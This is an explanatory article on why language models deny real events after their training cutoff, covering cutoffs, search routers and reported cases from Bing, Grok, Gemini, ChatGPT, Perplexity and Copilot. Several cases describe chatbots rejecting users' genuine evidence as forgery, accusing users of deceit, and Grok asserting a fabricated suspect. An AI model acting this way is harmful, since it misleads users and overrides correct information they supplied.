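# Why language models disbelieve real events that happened after their training cutoff

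## What does it mean for a model to disbelieve a real event?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing that ends at some date, so whatever it can recall unaided comes from before then. People then ask it about later events. Often it handles the news without trouble or gives an answer that is merely out of date, but sometimes it responds that the event never happened and that the article describing it must be a hoax or fiction.

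"Disbelief" is shorthand for that last kind of output. Philosophers dispute whether a language model holds beliefs the way a person does, but either way, the practical problem is that the model rejects a true report as false.

### Cutoffs, context and search

A model's training data contains little or no text from after a certain date, called its *training cutoff*. Anything that happens later is a *post-cutoff event* for that model. According to Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a model may lack information about such events.

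A single cutoff date makes the end of a model's knowledge look sharper than it is. *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google DeepMind's technical summary of one of Google's faster models, gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, one for the end of the training data and one for the end of reliable knowledge. For Claude Fable 5, both are in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*.

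A model's *stored knowledge* is what it can recall from training without being shown anything. Research papers call it parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It doesn't change after training ends. The *context* is everything the model receives in the conversation, including instructions, the user's messages, documents, and search results. Without further training, a model can get information about events after its cutoff only through the context.

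Part of the context usually comes from the operator, the company or developer who runs the service. The operator's *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, often including the current date. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted part of Claude Opus 5's system prompt on his weblog. Anthropic had suspended access to two of its other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and had restored it on 1 July. Opus 5's training data ended too early to include these events, so Anthropic put the dates in the system prompt, along with a statement that the model knew of the events only from this notice. Anthropic also instructed the model to confirm them matter-of-factly and not to deny that the suspension had happened. The passage doesn't show how often Opus 5 would have denied the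 suspension without these instructions, but it suggests that Anthropic had reason to expect denials.

Many models can also search the web, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. An operator may leave out the search tool, and Anthropic's *Models overview* says that an organisation's administrator can disable it. Even when search is available, the model has to use it, and the results are only added to its context, where it can dismiss them just as it can dismiss an article the user pastes in.

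### Why models outlive their cutoffs

Every model's knowledge is already some months old when the model is released. Anthropic's four current Claude models all have a cutoff of June 2026. Anthropic released the strongest, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, the same day it published *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, along with its safety report on the model, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, gives the model's cutoff as 18 May 2026, so its knowledge was six months old at release. Much of that delay is hard to avoid, because after the first long round of training on text, developers train the model further to make it a usable assistant and then test it for safety.

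A model's stored knowledge keeps aging while the model stays in service. The earlier GPT-6 Astra has a cutoff of 30 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Amazon's cloud business launched the model on 8 September 2026 and will withdraw it no sooner than 8 September 2027, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, when its stored knowledge will be more than sixteen months old. Anthropic will retire Claude Fable 5 no earlier than 9 June 2027, about seventeen months after its cutoff. Some old models stay available for a long time because businesses build products around a particular model's behaviour and don't want it replaced. Anthropic's help page on cutoffs lists Claude Opus 3, with training data up to August 2023, alongside Claude Opus 4.7, whose data runs to January 2026.

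### One election, four responses

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025. On 8 May the cardinals elected Robert Prevost, an American, who took the name Leo XIV. He was still pope in late September 2026, when ABC News published *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026).

Many models have training text that ends before that election. An older version of Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives March 2025 as the end date for Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a January 2025 cutoff, though the version listed in *Gemini models*, Google's guide for developers, dates from November 2025, half a year after the conclave. All three models have Francis as pope in their stored knowledge.

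Suppose a user pastes the ABC News report into one of these models and asks for a summary. The headline alone is odd compared with the training text, because it describes a pope unknown to the model contradicting the American president about artificial intelligence. The model might respond in four ways.

The model might accept the report. *Acceptance* means that the model treats the event as real, calls Leo the pope and writes the summary. It doesn't require certainty, so a model that relies on ABC News's report and mentions that the election happened after its training data ends has still accepted the event.

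A *stale answer* is one that was true at the cutoff and that the model gives as if it were still true. The easiest way to get one is to ask who the pope is without supplying a recent news report. The model then answers "Francis", as several chatbots did in a 2025 study by public broadcasters. A model can also give a stale answer when the report is in its context, for example by changing Leo to Francis in a summary without saying so.

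In *abstention*, the model replies that it cannot tell whether the event happened, because its training data ends in March 2025, the article describes something later, and it has no way to check. This may be the most accurate reply for a model without search, but it is not always the most useful. If a user wants a summary, the model can still provide one without confirming that the article is true.

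The fourth response is *denial*. The model says that there is no Pope Leo XIV, or that the article is fabricated. It may also advise the user to consult a reputable news organisation, even though the article came from one.

Some replies are hard to classify. "As of March 2025 the pope was Francis, and that may have changed" contains the stale fact, but it is true as written and belongs with abstention. "I have no record of a Pope Leo XIV" is harder. It is literally a correct statement about the model's training, but many users will take it to mean that no such pope exists, so a researcher scoring the reply must decide which reading counts.

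### Two errors, and why they pull against each other

Models should not simply believe what people show them, because some of it is false. Suppose a second user pastes in an invented article in which the cardinals elect Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, on 8 May 2025, and he takes the name Paul VII. A model can now go wrong either by rejecting a true report or by accepting a false one.

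| | The model accepts the claim | The model rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim:** the cardinals elected Prevost, who became Leo XIV | Correct | False rejection |
| **Invented claim:** the cardinals elected Parolin, who became Paul VII | False acceptance | Correct |

*False rejection* is judging a true claim to be false, and denial is its most explicit form. *False acceptance*, commonly called gullibility, is judging an invented claim to be true. Abstention is neither error and does not appear in the table, so anyone measuring the two errors has to count it separately.

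Anthropic (2026), in the model reports on its Transparency Hub, describes a test in which Claude models answered factual questions on 41 subjects without looking anything up. The company marked each answer right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones, so it must have declined less often. Counting only the right answers would have missed the increase in wrong ones. The questions tested stored knowledge, not the handling of news, but the same three categories apply to answers about news.

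A model can easily avoid one of these errors by always making the other. If it rejects every claim about events after its cutoff, it will never accept the invented Pope Paul VII, but it will also reject the real Leo XIV. If it accepts every such claim, it will accept both popes. So a low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

How often a model goes wrong in practice also depends on what people bring to it. Let *p* be the share of incoming claims that are true, *r* the rate at which the model rejects true claims, and *a* the rate at which it accepts invented ones. The share of all claims that it misjudges is then

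*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *a*.

Suppose a hypothetical model rejects 20% of true claims about recent events and accepts 5% of invented ones. If nine in ten of the claims it receives are true, as might be the case when it summarises the morning's newspapers, it misjudges 18.5% of them. The same model misjudges 6.5% if only one in ten is true, as might be the case for a service that collects suspected hoaxes. Developers who tune it mostly on hoaxes will see the lower error rate and may think its scepticism is about right.

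That formula also gives the two errors equal weight, though they are rarely equally harmful. Believing a false story about a bank run is worse than doubting a true one about a football transfer.

### Why the true claim and the invented one look alike

A *knowledge conflict* arises when the context contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Both articles create the same conflict, since each has someone other than Francis as pope. Leo's election is a *genuine update*, a real change that makes a stored fact out of date. Nothing in the model's stored knowledge identifies the election as a genuine update, because the training text contains no account of a 2025 conclave, real or imaginary.

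Plausibility is a poor guide here and may even favor the false story. Before the conclave, commentators widely regarded Parolin as a front-runner, and people had long assumed that the cardinals would not choose an American. A model with a March 2025 cutoff that picked the story that sounded more likely could well pick Paul VII.

When a model has no record of a supposed older event, that is good evidence that the event didn't happen. If someone tells the model that the cardinals elected a new pope in 2019, the missing record counts heavily against the claim, because a real election would have left an enormous number of traces in the training text. But Leo's election in May 2025 came after the model's cutoff, so the training text would lack an account of it whether or not it happened. The missing record is equally likely on both hypotheses, which makes the likelihood ratio 1, and by Bayes'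 rule the odds don't change. A model that denies the election because it has no record of it is applying reasoning that only works for events before the cutoff.

To avoid that mistake, the model needs a fair idea of when its cutoff is and how much time has passed since then, but its estimate of the current year is often too early. Cutoffs that vary by domain make this harder. Gemini 3.8 Flash has an official cutoff of March 2026, so it should have seen plenty of text about a papal election in May 2025, and finding none would normally be a reason for doubt. But if church affairs are among the domains where its knowledge stops at January 2025, the gap is not evidence against the election.

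So a model has to rely largely on evidence outside its stored knowledge to tell Leo XIV from Paul VII, such as the current date, where the article came from, and whether other sources agree. General knowledge helps a little. Since Francis was 88 and popes have successors, a model can reasonably expect a new pope at some point, but it can't infer his name.

### Why denial does more harm than a stale answer

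If a user asks who the pope is and the model answers "Francis", the user gets one outdated fact. The mistake is obvious and fairly harmless to users who already know about Leo, and others will soon learn about him from the news.

Denial is harmful at that point because the model is rejecting a correction. The user in the example was correctly informed and had the evidence, and the model responded that they had been deceived. Someone who trusts the model more than the article gives up a true belief and perhaps some confidence in ABC News. Arguing may not help. If the model treats the first report as a forgery, it can treat later reports the same way and interpret a large amount of good evidence as an elaborate hoax.

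Stale answers could still do more harm in total, since simply asking a question can produce one and a user who doesn't know the current answer can't tell that it's out of date. But a single denial is worse than a single stale answer, especially when no person reads the reply. If a website uses a model to screen posts for misinformation, a denial can lead the site to remove a true report before anyone can object.

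## What happened in the best-known cases?

Most of the denials that reached the press began with an ordinary question about a film, a politician or the morning's news. Nearly all the evidence consists of screenshots and users' own descriptions. People post a chatbot's absurd replies and ignore its unremarkable ones, so these cases don't show how often denials happen. Several users argued with the chatbot and published the exchange, so readers can follow those denials step by step.

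### Bing and the year 2022

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot could search the web and summarise the results (Willison, *Bing*, 2023). Within a week or so, a user asked it where to see *Avatar: The Way of Water* in Blackpool, England. Pringle described screenshots of the exchange for *Fortune* in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (2023).

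Bing replied that the film was not showing yet because it would come out on 16 December 2022. It then correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2023, and wrote that this was before 16 December 2022. The model evidently had the right year but put the two dates in the wrong order. Bing then kept its claim about the film and abandoned the correct date, writing that it was "very confident" the year was 2022.

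The user checked the calendar on a phone and objected that it was 2023. Bing suggested that the phone was faulty or that the user had changed its date by accident. Bing never changed its answer, and it finished by recommending that the user apologize, change the subject, or start a new conversation with "a better attitude". Microsoft told *Fortune* that the product was a preview and that the company expected mistakes.

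Bing's chatbot first gave an outdated answer, and began denying the facts only when the user presented evidence that it then had to explain away. Later chatbots were more polite, but several of their denials developed in the same way.

### Grok, Perplexity and the killing of Charlie Kirk

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at Utah Valley University. Videos of the shooting spread quickly on X, where users can tag Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and get a public reply. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* describes one exchange. A user asked whether Kirk could have survived, and Grok replied that he was taking a "roast" in stride and would survive easily. When another user pointed out that Kirk had been shot in the neck, Grok called the footage a meme video with edited effects.

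The footage was authentic. Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed several of the videos and found no sign of tampering, according to *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard also found a second chatbot making the same mistake. On 11 September the X account of Perplexity, an AI search service, posted a reply to a user saying that a post about the killing contained misinformation and that Kirk was still alive.

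An early training cutoff can't fully explain Grok's replies. Engadget describes an exchange in which Grok wrote that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death, but then treated the confirmation as part of a satirical meme. Those reports were in the model's context, whether from a search or from the user's post, and it misread them.

Official statements changed Grok's answer, but only for a while. Futurism reported that Grok cited official statements in conceding Kirk's death, but wrote the next morning that he was "alive and active" and that Fox, CNN and the *New York Times* showed no such event. Engadget found that by that same morning Grok seemed to accept that Kirk was dead, while still referring to an unrelated "meme video". Both reports can be right, because Grok answers people in many separate threads, and a correction in one thread doesn't change the stored knowledge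 it uses in the next.

Grok made the opposite error about the same shooting. It identified the suspect as Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker who was in Toronto at the time, and credited CNN, the *New York Times* and Fox News, none of which had reported this. According to Futurism, the name came from an account impersonating a Fox affiliate in Reno. Within about a day, Grok had rejected an authentic video and accepted a claim from a fake news account. Making it generally more sceptical might have kept it from naming Mallinson, but would also have strengthened the denials that Kirk was dead.

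Access to live information brings its own risks. *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, an AFP story carried by eNCA, cites a NewsGuard audit from the same month. The audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims on controversial news topics at nearly double the rate of a year earlier. NewsGuard attributed much of the rise to chatbots declining fewer questions. It added that they now draw on live web searches, where propagandists sometimes plant material for them to find.

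### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 one day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). The model's training data ran only through 2024, and it initially had no internet access, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, but it repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove this and suggested that he was deliberately misleading it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, and it accused him of trickery and gaslighting, according to Digital Watch.

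Then Gemini 3 gained access to live information. It accepted the date, wrote that it was astonished, and apologised.

Of all the published cases, this one shows most clearly what changed the answer, because the model and the user stayed the same and the search tool was the main difference. But it is a single conversation, and it isn't obvious why a search result convinced Gemini 3 when Karpathy's evidence didn't, since both reach the model as material in its context. The most likely reason is that Gemini 3 could suspect Karpathy of deceiving it but had no one to suspect when the evidence came from search. Gemini 3 doesn't always accept recent material, though. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model's reasoning treated a nonfiction newsletter set in 2025 as purely fictional.

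An earlier Gemini model had already made a similar mistake, though less dramatically. In April 2025 a user of Google's developer forum posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. While working on a script, the model noted in its reasoning that some dates in 2025 were "far in the future" and attributed this to a problem with the clock on the user's machine. The user asked what day it thought it was. The model apologised at once for its "complete error" and retracted the remark about the clock, but it still assumed it was 2024 and wrote that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away.

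Bing had attributed the conflicting date to a faulty phone clock, and Gemini 2.5 attributed it to a faulty computer clock. Clocks do go wrong, so both explanations are reasonable if a model assumes it is still the year of its training data. This makes the error hard for the model to detect.

### ChatGPT, Perplexity and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 a.m. US Eastern time, *Wired* asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as Perplexity, why the United States had done so. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces parts of the answers.

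"That didn't happen," ChatGPT told *Wired*. It said Maduro was still in power and the questioner had probably confused real events with dramatic descriptions of them online. It suggested that the confusion might have come from sensational headlines, social media misinformation, or mistaking sanctions and criminal charges for military action. Perplexity answered that credible reporting did not support the question's premise, and that such sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. *Wired* had offered no evidence beyond the question, so both chatbots assumed without prompting that the user had been misled and suggested how.

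Claude and Google's Gemini got the story right, according to Gary Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, had commented on the failures for *Wired*. When he tried the question himself a couple of hours later, ChatGPT no longer denied the capture. Commenters on Slashdot reported correct answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot that afternoon. Two days later, Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok a set of questions about the capture, and most of the chatbots answered accurately.

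Marcus suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism offered another explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When the centre put *Wired*'s question to ChatGPT again on Monday 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model since Saturday, so the model's stored knowledge was probably no newer. If the cutoff alone had determined the answer, ChatGPT would still have denied the capture. The Tow Center concluded that the system had decided differently about whether to search.

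Chatbots with a search tool don't use it for every question, because searching takes time and costs money. An automated system, often called a router, uses the question's wording and context to determine whether to search. AI companies don't disclose how their routers work. A router can wrongly skip a search, and then the user gets an answer based on information from before the cutoff, with no sign that a search was possible.

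Repeating one question once isn't enough to show whether the router was erratic or somebody at OpenAI had fixed it in the meantime. There was also much more coverage to find by Monday. But the Tow Center's main inference holds either way, since a patch to the search system wouldn't change the model's training either.

Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, this meant that something about the wording or context led the system to use less computing power on the question, and the answer could then rest on old data. If that is what happened, the system may use the least computing power on the news that most needs checking, because a startling question is more likely to look like abuse than a dull one.

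The Tow Center called Perplexity's reply "technically accurate" because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". That is generous, since the date applied only to his presidency and the reply denied the invasion without any such limit. The phrase does show that Perplexity had fairly recent information. The ChatGPT version that *Wired* tested made the same mistake with a cutoff more than a year earlier, in September 2024, according to CJR.

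### Machado's Nobel Prize

On 6 January 2026, the philosopher Brian Earp was reading a *New York Times* article about who might lead Venezuela next. It mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that María Corina Machado, the opposition leader, had won in October 2025. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) recounts asking ChatGPT 5.2 why she had received it.

ChatGPT replied that she had not. It said she had received the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize in 2024, together with Edmundo González Urrutia, and that people loosely call that a peace prize. Earp pasted in the sentence from the *New York Times*. ChatGPT said the newspaper was "factually wrong", had probably confused the two awards, and should print a correction. Earp then sent a screenshot of a source he had found on Google that seemed to confirm the award. He writes that ChatGPT kept denying it as he pushed back, giving one plausible-sounding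 explanation after another.

The model was right that Machado had won the Sakharov Prize in 2024, which made its denial of her 2025 Nobel Peace Prize more persuasive. Journalists do confuse awards, so a mix-up could have explained a mistaken report. But winning one prize in 2024 is no evidence against winning a different one in 2025, and the model had no reason to think the report was mistaken.

Earp's exchange also suggests that ChatGPT's cutoff varies by model. The European Parliament announced that Sakharov Prize in late October 2024, so unless ChatGPT 5.2 had looked the prize up, its knowledge extended past September 2024, the cutoff CJR gives for the version in *Wired*'s test. ChatGPT runs on several models, so one cutoff date shouldn't be applied to all of them. Neither model had the event it was asked about in its stored knowledge, so the difference in cutoffs doesn't make either answer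 correct.

### Denials months after the event

The denials didn't fade as the news became established, because the models' stored knowledge didn't change. Users of ChatGPT and Copilot were still arguing with the chatbots about Maduro in the spring.

The longest published argument appears in *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, an April 2026 post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite. ChatGPT first denied that Sanae Takaichi was prime minister of Japan, an office she had held since October 2025. It conceded after a month, but on the same day it denied Maduro's capture. The blogger responded by listing sources including CNN, Al Jazeera, NPR and the Congressional Research Service, and pointed out that outlets critical of US foreign policy agreed with the rest.

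ChatGPT answered that the list did "not correspond to reality". It suggested that a search tool might have assembled articles that did not exist, or that somebody might have vandalised Wikipedia or forged the pages. Its main argument was that the capture of a head of state would have led to emergency sessions at the United Nations and front-page coverage everywhere, and that there was no record of either.

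This is the argument from a missing record, which doesn't work for an event after the cutoff. ChatGPT considered the possibility that its training data had missed the capture, but rejected it because the event was too big to miss. By that reasoning, the more important the news is, the more confidently a model will deny it. In the same conversation, ChatGPT described what it should have said, roughly that it wasn't aware of the event and somebody would need to verify it, but then went back to denying the capture.

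The blogger returned on 22 May to ask about Zohran Mamdani, who had become mayor of New York on 1 January and whose election ChatGPT had also denied. This time ChatGPT withdrew the denial, but a few lines later it said it had overcorrected, since it had no evidence for the new position either. It ended up neither affirming nor denying that he had been elected.

The same post reprints an account by the writer Abe Gurko, who was using ChatGPT in April to edit an article that mentioned Mayor Mamdani. ChatGPT told him the mayor was Eric Adams. Gurko argued until it agreed with him, then wrote an article about the argument and showed ChatGPT the edited text. It replied that Adams was still mayor and that Gurko could not publish the piece as written. A less certain writer might have accepted the edit and published a false statement.

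On 2 May 2026 Coleman (2026) posted a similar complaint about Copilot on Microsoft's support forum, titled *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*. He writes that he gave the chatbot links and screenshots from the *New York Times* and the US defence department, and it replied that the sites were not real. When he mentioned thousands of media reports, it said they did not exist. He then showed it an account of the capture from Claude, but by his account Copilot still did not change its answer and called the text hallucinated content that looked like news.

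Copilot also objected that the Department of Defense was not called the Department of War, a name the US government had begun using in September 2025. A genuine document from 2026 will often contain several facts that are missing from an older model's training data, and each can look like a sign of forgery. More evidence can therefore strengthen the model's disbelief, because every new document adds unfamiliar details.

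An automated assistant on the forum, run by a different language model, replied to Coleman within seconds. It suggested that Copilot's safety filters might treat some political claims as likely misinformation, and that its systems might treat screenshots and partial links as unreliable. Since a language model wrote the reply, it is a guess and not a statement from Microsoft.

The most recent published denial, a minor one, comes from a trial that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) began in February and reported in August. Its staff asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about circulating claims, once before publishing a fact check and once after. One question was whether Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had banned Mamdani from the country. Grok correctly answered that he had not, but attributed an invented remark to Mamdani. After the fact check came out,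 Grok dropped the remark but wrongly added that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months. In all but a few, the chatbots accepted something false or mislabelled a picture, for example by calling an AI-generated image of a broken aircraft window real. The count doesn't show that chatbots generally accept false claims more often than they reject true ones, because the charity chose claims that its fact checkers were already investigating. Most of those were false or misleading, so the chatbots had few chances to reject a true one.

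### Stale answers in a study of 3,000 responses

Outdated answers are much better documented than denials. Public broadcasters in the European Broadcasting Union, led by the BBC, ran the largest study of how chatbots handle news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Almost half had at least one significant problem, and a fifth had major accuracy problems, a category that includes both invented and outdated details.

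The broadcasters asked their questions between late May and early June 2025, when Leo XIV had been pope for a few weeks. According to RNZ (2025), ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the pope was Francis, and Copilot and Gemini told the Dutch broadcasters NOS and NPO the same. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that assistants in the study also named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him, and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had taken over.

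None of these answers rejected a report. A user who asks "Who is the pope?" isn't implying that anything has changed, so a model can answer from stored knowledge without contradicting the user. *Wired* asked why the United States had captured Maduro. A model without that information must accept the premise that the capture happened, question it or deny it. The same gap in knowledge can therefore lead to an outdated answer to one question and a denial in answer to another.

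So the study's figures can't be used to estimate how common denials are. The accuracy category mixes several kinds of error, and the models are now well over a year old. More recent work suggests that stale answers, at least, have persisted. In the second half of 2026, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported on ten weeks of daily questions to leading chatbots. The chatbots gave reliable answers to many of the 22 questions that Full Fact's staff analysed, but they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in policy.

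### What went wrong in each case

The search tool failed at different points in these cases, or was missing altogether.

| Case | Was recent information available? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | Yes, it stated the correct date | It misread the date |
| Grok, September 2025 | Yes, it mentioned the news reports | It misread live sources |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | Only from the user, until search was on | No search |
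| ChatGPT, 3 January 2026 | Through a search tool | The system did not search |
| Perplexity, 3 January 2026 | Through a search tool | The system flagged the question and gave it fewer resources |
| ChatGPT and Copilot, January to May 2026 | From the users | They rejected the users' evidence; whether they searched is unclear |

Each fault needs a different fix. Turning on the search tool was enough to correct Gemini 3. ChatGPT already had a search tool in January, so OpenAI needed a router that could detect questions about the news. Neither fix would have corrected Grok's error, because Grok had the reports but misclassified them as satire.

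The last row is the hardest to diagnose because the user usually can't tell whether the model searched. ChatGPT told the blogger that there was no trace of Maduro's capture in mainstream reporting, and Copilot told Coleman much the same. Both answers read like the result of a search, but a model can write such answers without looking anything up.

The lack of a search explains why a model doesn't know about an event, but not why it denies the event instead of saying it can't tell. Even without a search tool, ChatGPT could have replied on 3 January that it had no information after its cutoff and had not checked the news.

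### Who is responsible?

*Wired* described the false answers about Maduro as "expected behavior" for models with a training cutoff, and reminded readers that chatbots are likely to be out of date. The Tow Center objected that this makes users responsible for anticipating whether a chatbot will search, a decision they can't see or control. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search depending on the question, and Perplexity advertises real-time web content. CJR argues that it is a "product defect" when a product sold on those terms fails to search in response to a plain question about the news.

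*Wired*'s phrase fits a language model on its own, and Marcus makes the same point when he writes that pure language models are inevitably stuck in the past. But *Wired*'s readers use products that include a search tool because the cutoff is well known, so the Tow Center has the stronger case. A company could fairly reply that no router will always choose correctly, and that searching for every question would be slow and expensive. That would excuse an occasional missed search, but not telling the user that the news is misinformation without checking.

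Companies have tended to answer such reports by questioning the test. OpenAI told Full Fact that the charity had tested its models through a developer interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT service. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. These are fair objections to Full Fact's test and a reason not to treat its error count as the error rate for ordinary users. They don't apply to *Wired*'s test, which used the free default versions because most people use them.

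Users can partly protect themselves. One commenter on Slashdot observed that Claude sometimes fails to look up a recent event but searches and reports accurately when told to. That works for people who already suspect the answer is out of date, but a denial that the event happened discourages that suspicion. The companies are better placed to act. For example, they can include a notice about recent events in the system prompt, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5, though it covers only the events somebody thought to list.

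## Why does a model take its training cutoff for the present?

In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 assumed it was still 2024, and in November 2025, Gemini 3 rejected evidence that it was already 2025. Both models assumed the current date was roughly when their training text ended.

A model learns about time from text, and people write from their own present. News stories from early 2025 mostly put 2024 in the past tense and 2026 in the future tense, so a model trained on them picks up the same pattern. The pattern doesn't change after the developer stops collecting text, so it goes out of date as the model ages. If nothing in the context gives the date, the model's most likely continuation still fits the time when its training text ends.

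A model could allow for the time that has passed since its cutoff. With no other information, a good guess at today's date would be about a year after the cutoff, given how long models stay in service. But the model would first need to estimate its cutoff correctly, and the training text makes the cutoff look earlier than it is.

### Why the last months are thin

People keep writing about a month long after it ends. An election in March leads to news stories that week, and then to analyses, court rulings, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions for years. Suppose that text about any month appears at a steady rate for two years. A collection that ends in June 2025 would then contain all the text about June 2023, about half of the text about June 2024, and a twenty-fourth of the text about June 2025. Real coverage is heaviest at the start, so the true decline is gentler, but the collection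 still has less text about its final months than people will eventually write. Since people also write a little about years that haven't happened yet, a recent month with little coverage can look much like a future one to the model.

The gap between Anthropic's two cutoff dates gives an idea of how long this thin period is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on text up to July 2025, but describes its knowledge as most extensive and reliable only through January. A later version of Anthropic's table of cutoff dates lists a five-month gap for two of three models and no gap for the third. Knowledge of minor events is thinnest, because models have thin knowledge of anything "rare, recent, or niche", according to Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*.

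Stated cutoffs can also be too early. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model may have some information from a few months after its stated cutoff, for instance because the developer collected users' ratings of its answers after the main training text. But these few facts don't make up for thin coverage of the months before the cutoff.

### Old pages in new collections

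Besides thin coverage, part of the problem is that even a recent collection of web pages contains a lot of old text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *effective cutoff* for the date of whichever version of a source a model matches best. A model can have one effective cutoff for Wikipedia and another for tax law, and both can differ from the cutoff its developer announces.

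They measured this with *perplexity*, a score for how badly a model predicts a piece of text. Low perplexity means the text is familiar. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. The month with the lowest average perplexity was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Three models trained on a collection called the Pile matched the March 2020 version of Wikipedia, which was the one included in the Pile. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best matched articles from mid-2019.

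To find the reason, Cheng and colleagues examined RedPajama's training data, which is public. More than 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Most developers rely heavily on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and a crawl made in 2023 contains many Wikipedia articles in versions going back to 2016, some of them copies on other websites. Developers run software to delete duplicates, but it misses copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can outnumber the new one. Old versions didn't outnumber the new one in the Pile because its makers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. The researchers found that a model trained on a deduplicated Pile had an earlier effective cutoff.

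The Pile models' effective cutoffs did match their stated cutoffs on *New York Times* articles, which don't go through years of revisions. The long lag therefore comes mainly from pages that people keep updating, such as an article on who holds an office.

*Set the Clock* (2024) found a similar lag in answers to questions. Meta's Llama 2 had training data up to 2022 but mostly answered time-sensitive questions with facts from around 2019. Training it further to answer as of 2022 improved its score for that year by up to 62%, even when the questions didn't mention a date. A short round of training is unlikely to have taught it that many new facts, so Llama 2 probably already had much of the newer information but wasn't using it.

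### The year a model implies and the year it states

A model that best matches a 2019 encyclopedia doesn't necessarily treat 2019 as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Stanford researchers van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by comparing the year that a model's grammar implies with the year it gives when asked.

The grammar test measured which verb the model was likely to produce after the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there". "Was" and "were" treat the year as past, while "is", "are" and "will" treat it as present or future. The test covered every year from 1950 to 2050. The model's implied current year was the first one for which the present and future forms were more likely than the past forms.

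They ran both the test and Cheng's method on 13 *base models*, which have had only the first long round of training on text.

| Model | Training data ends | Year implied by verb tense | Best-matching Wikipedia version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, Pythia 1.4B, GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | 2019 | March 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 | February or March 2020 |
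| Falcon-RW 7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 | January 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | 2022 | November 2020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |

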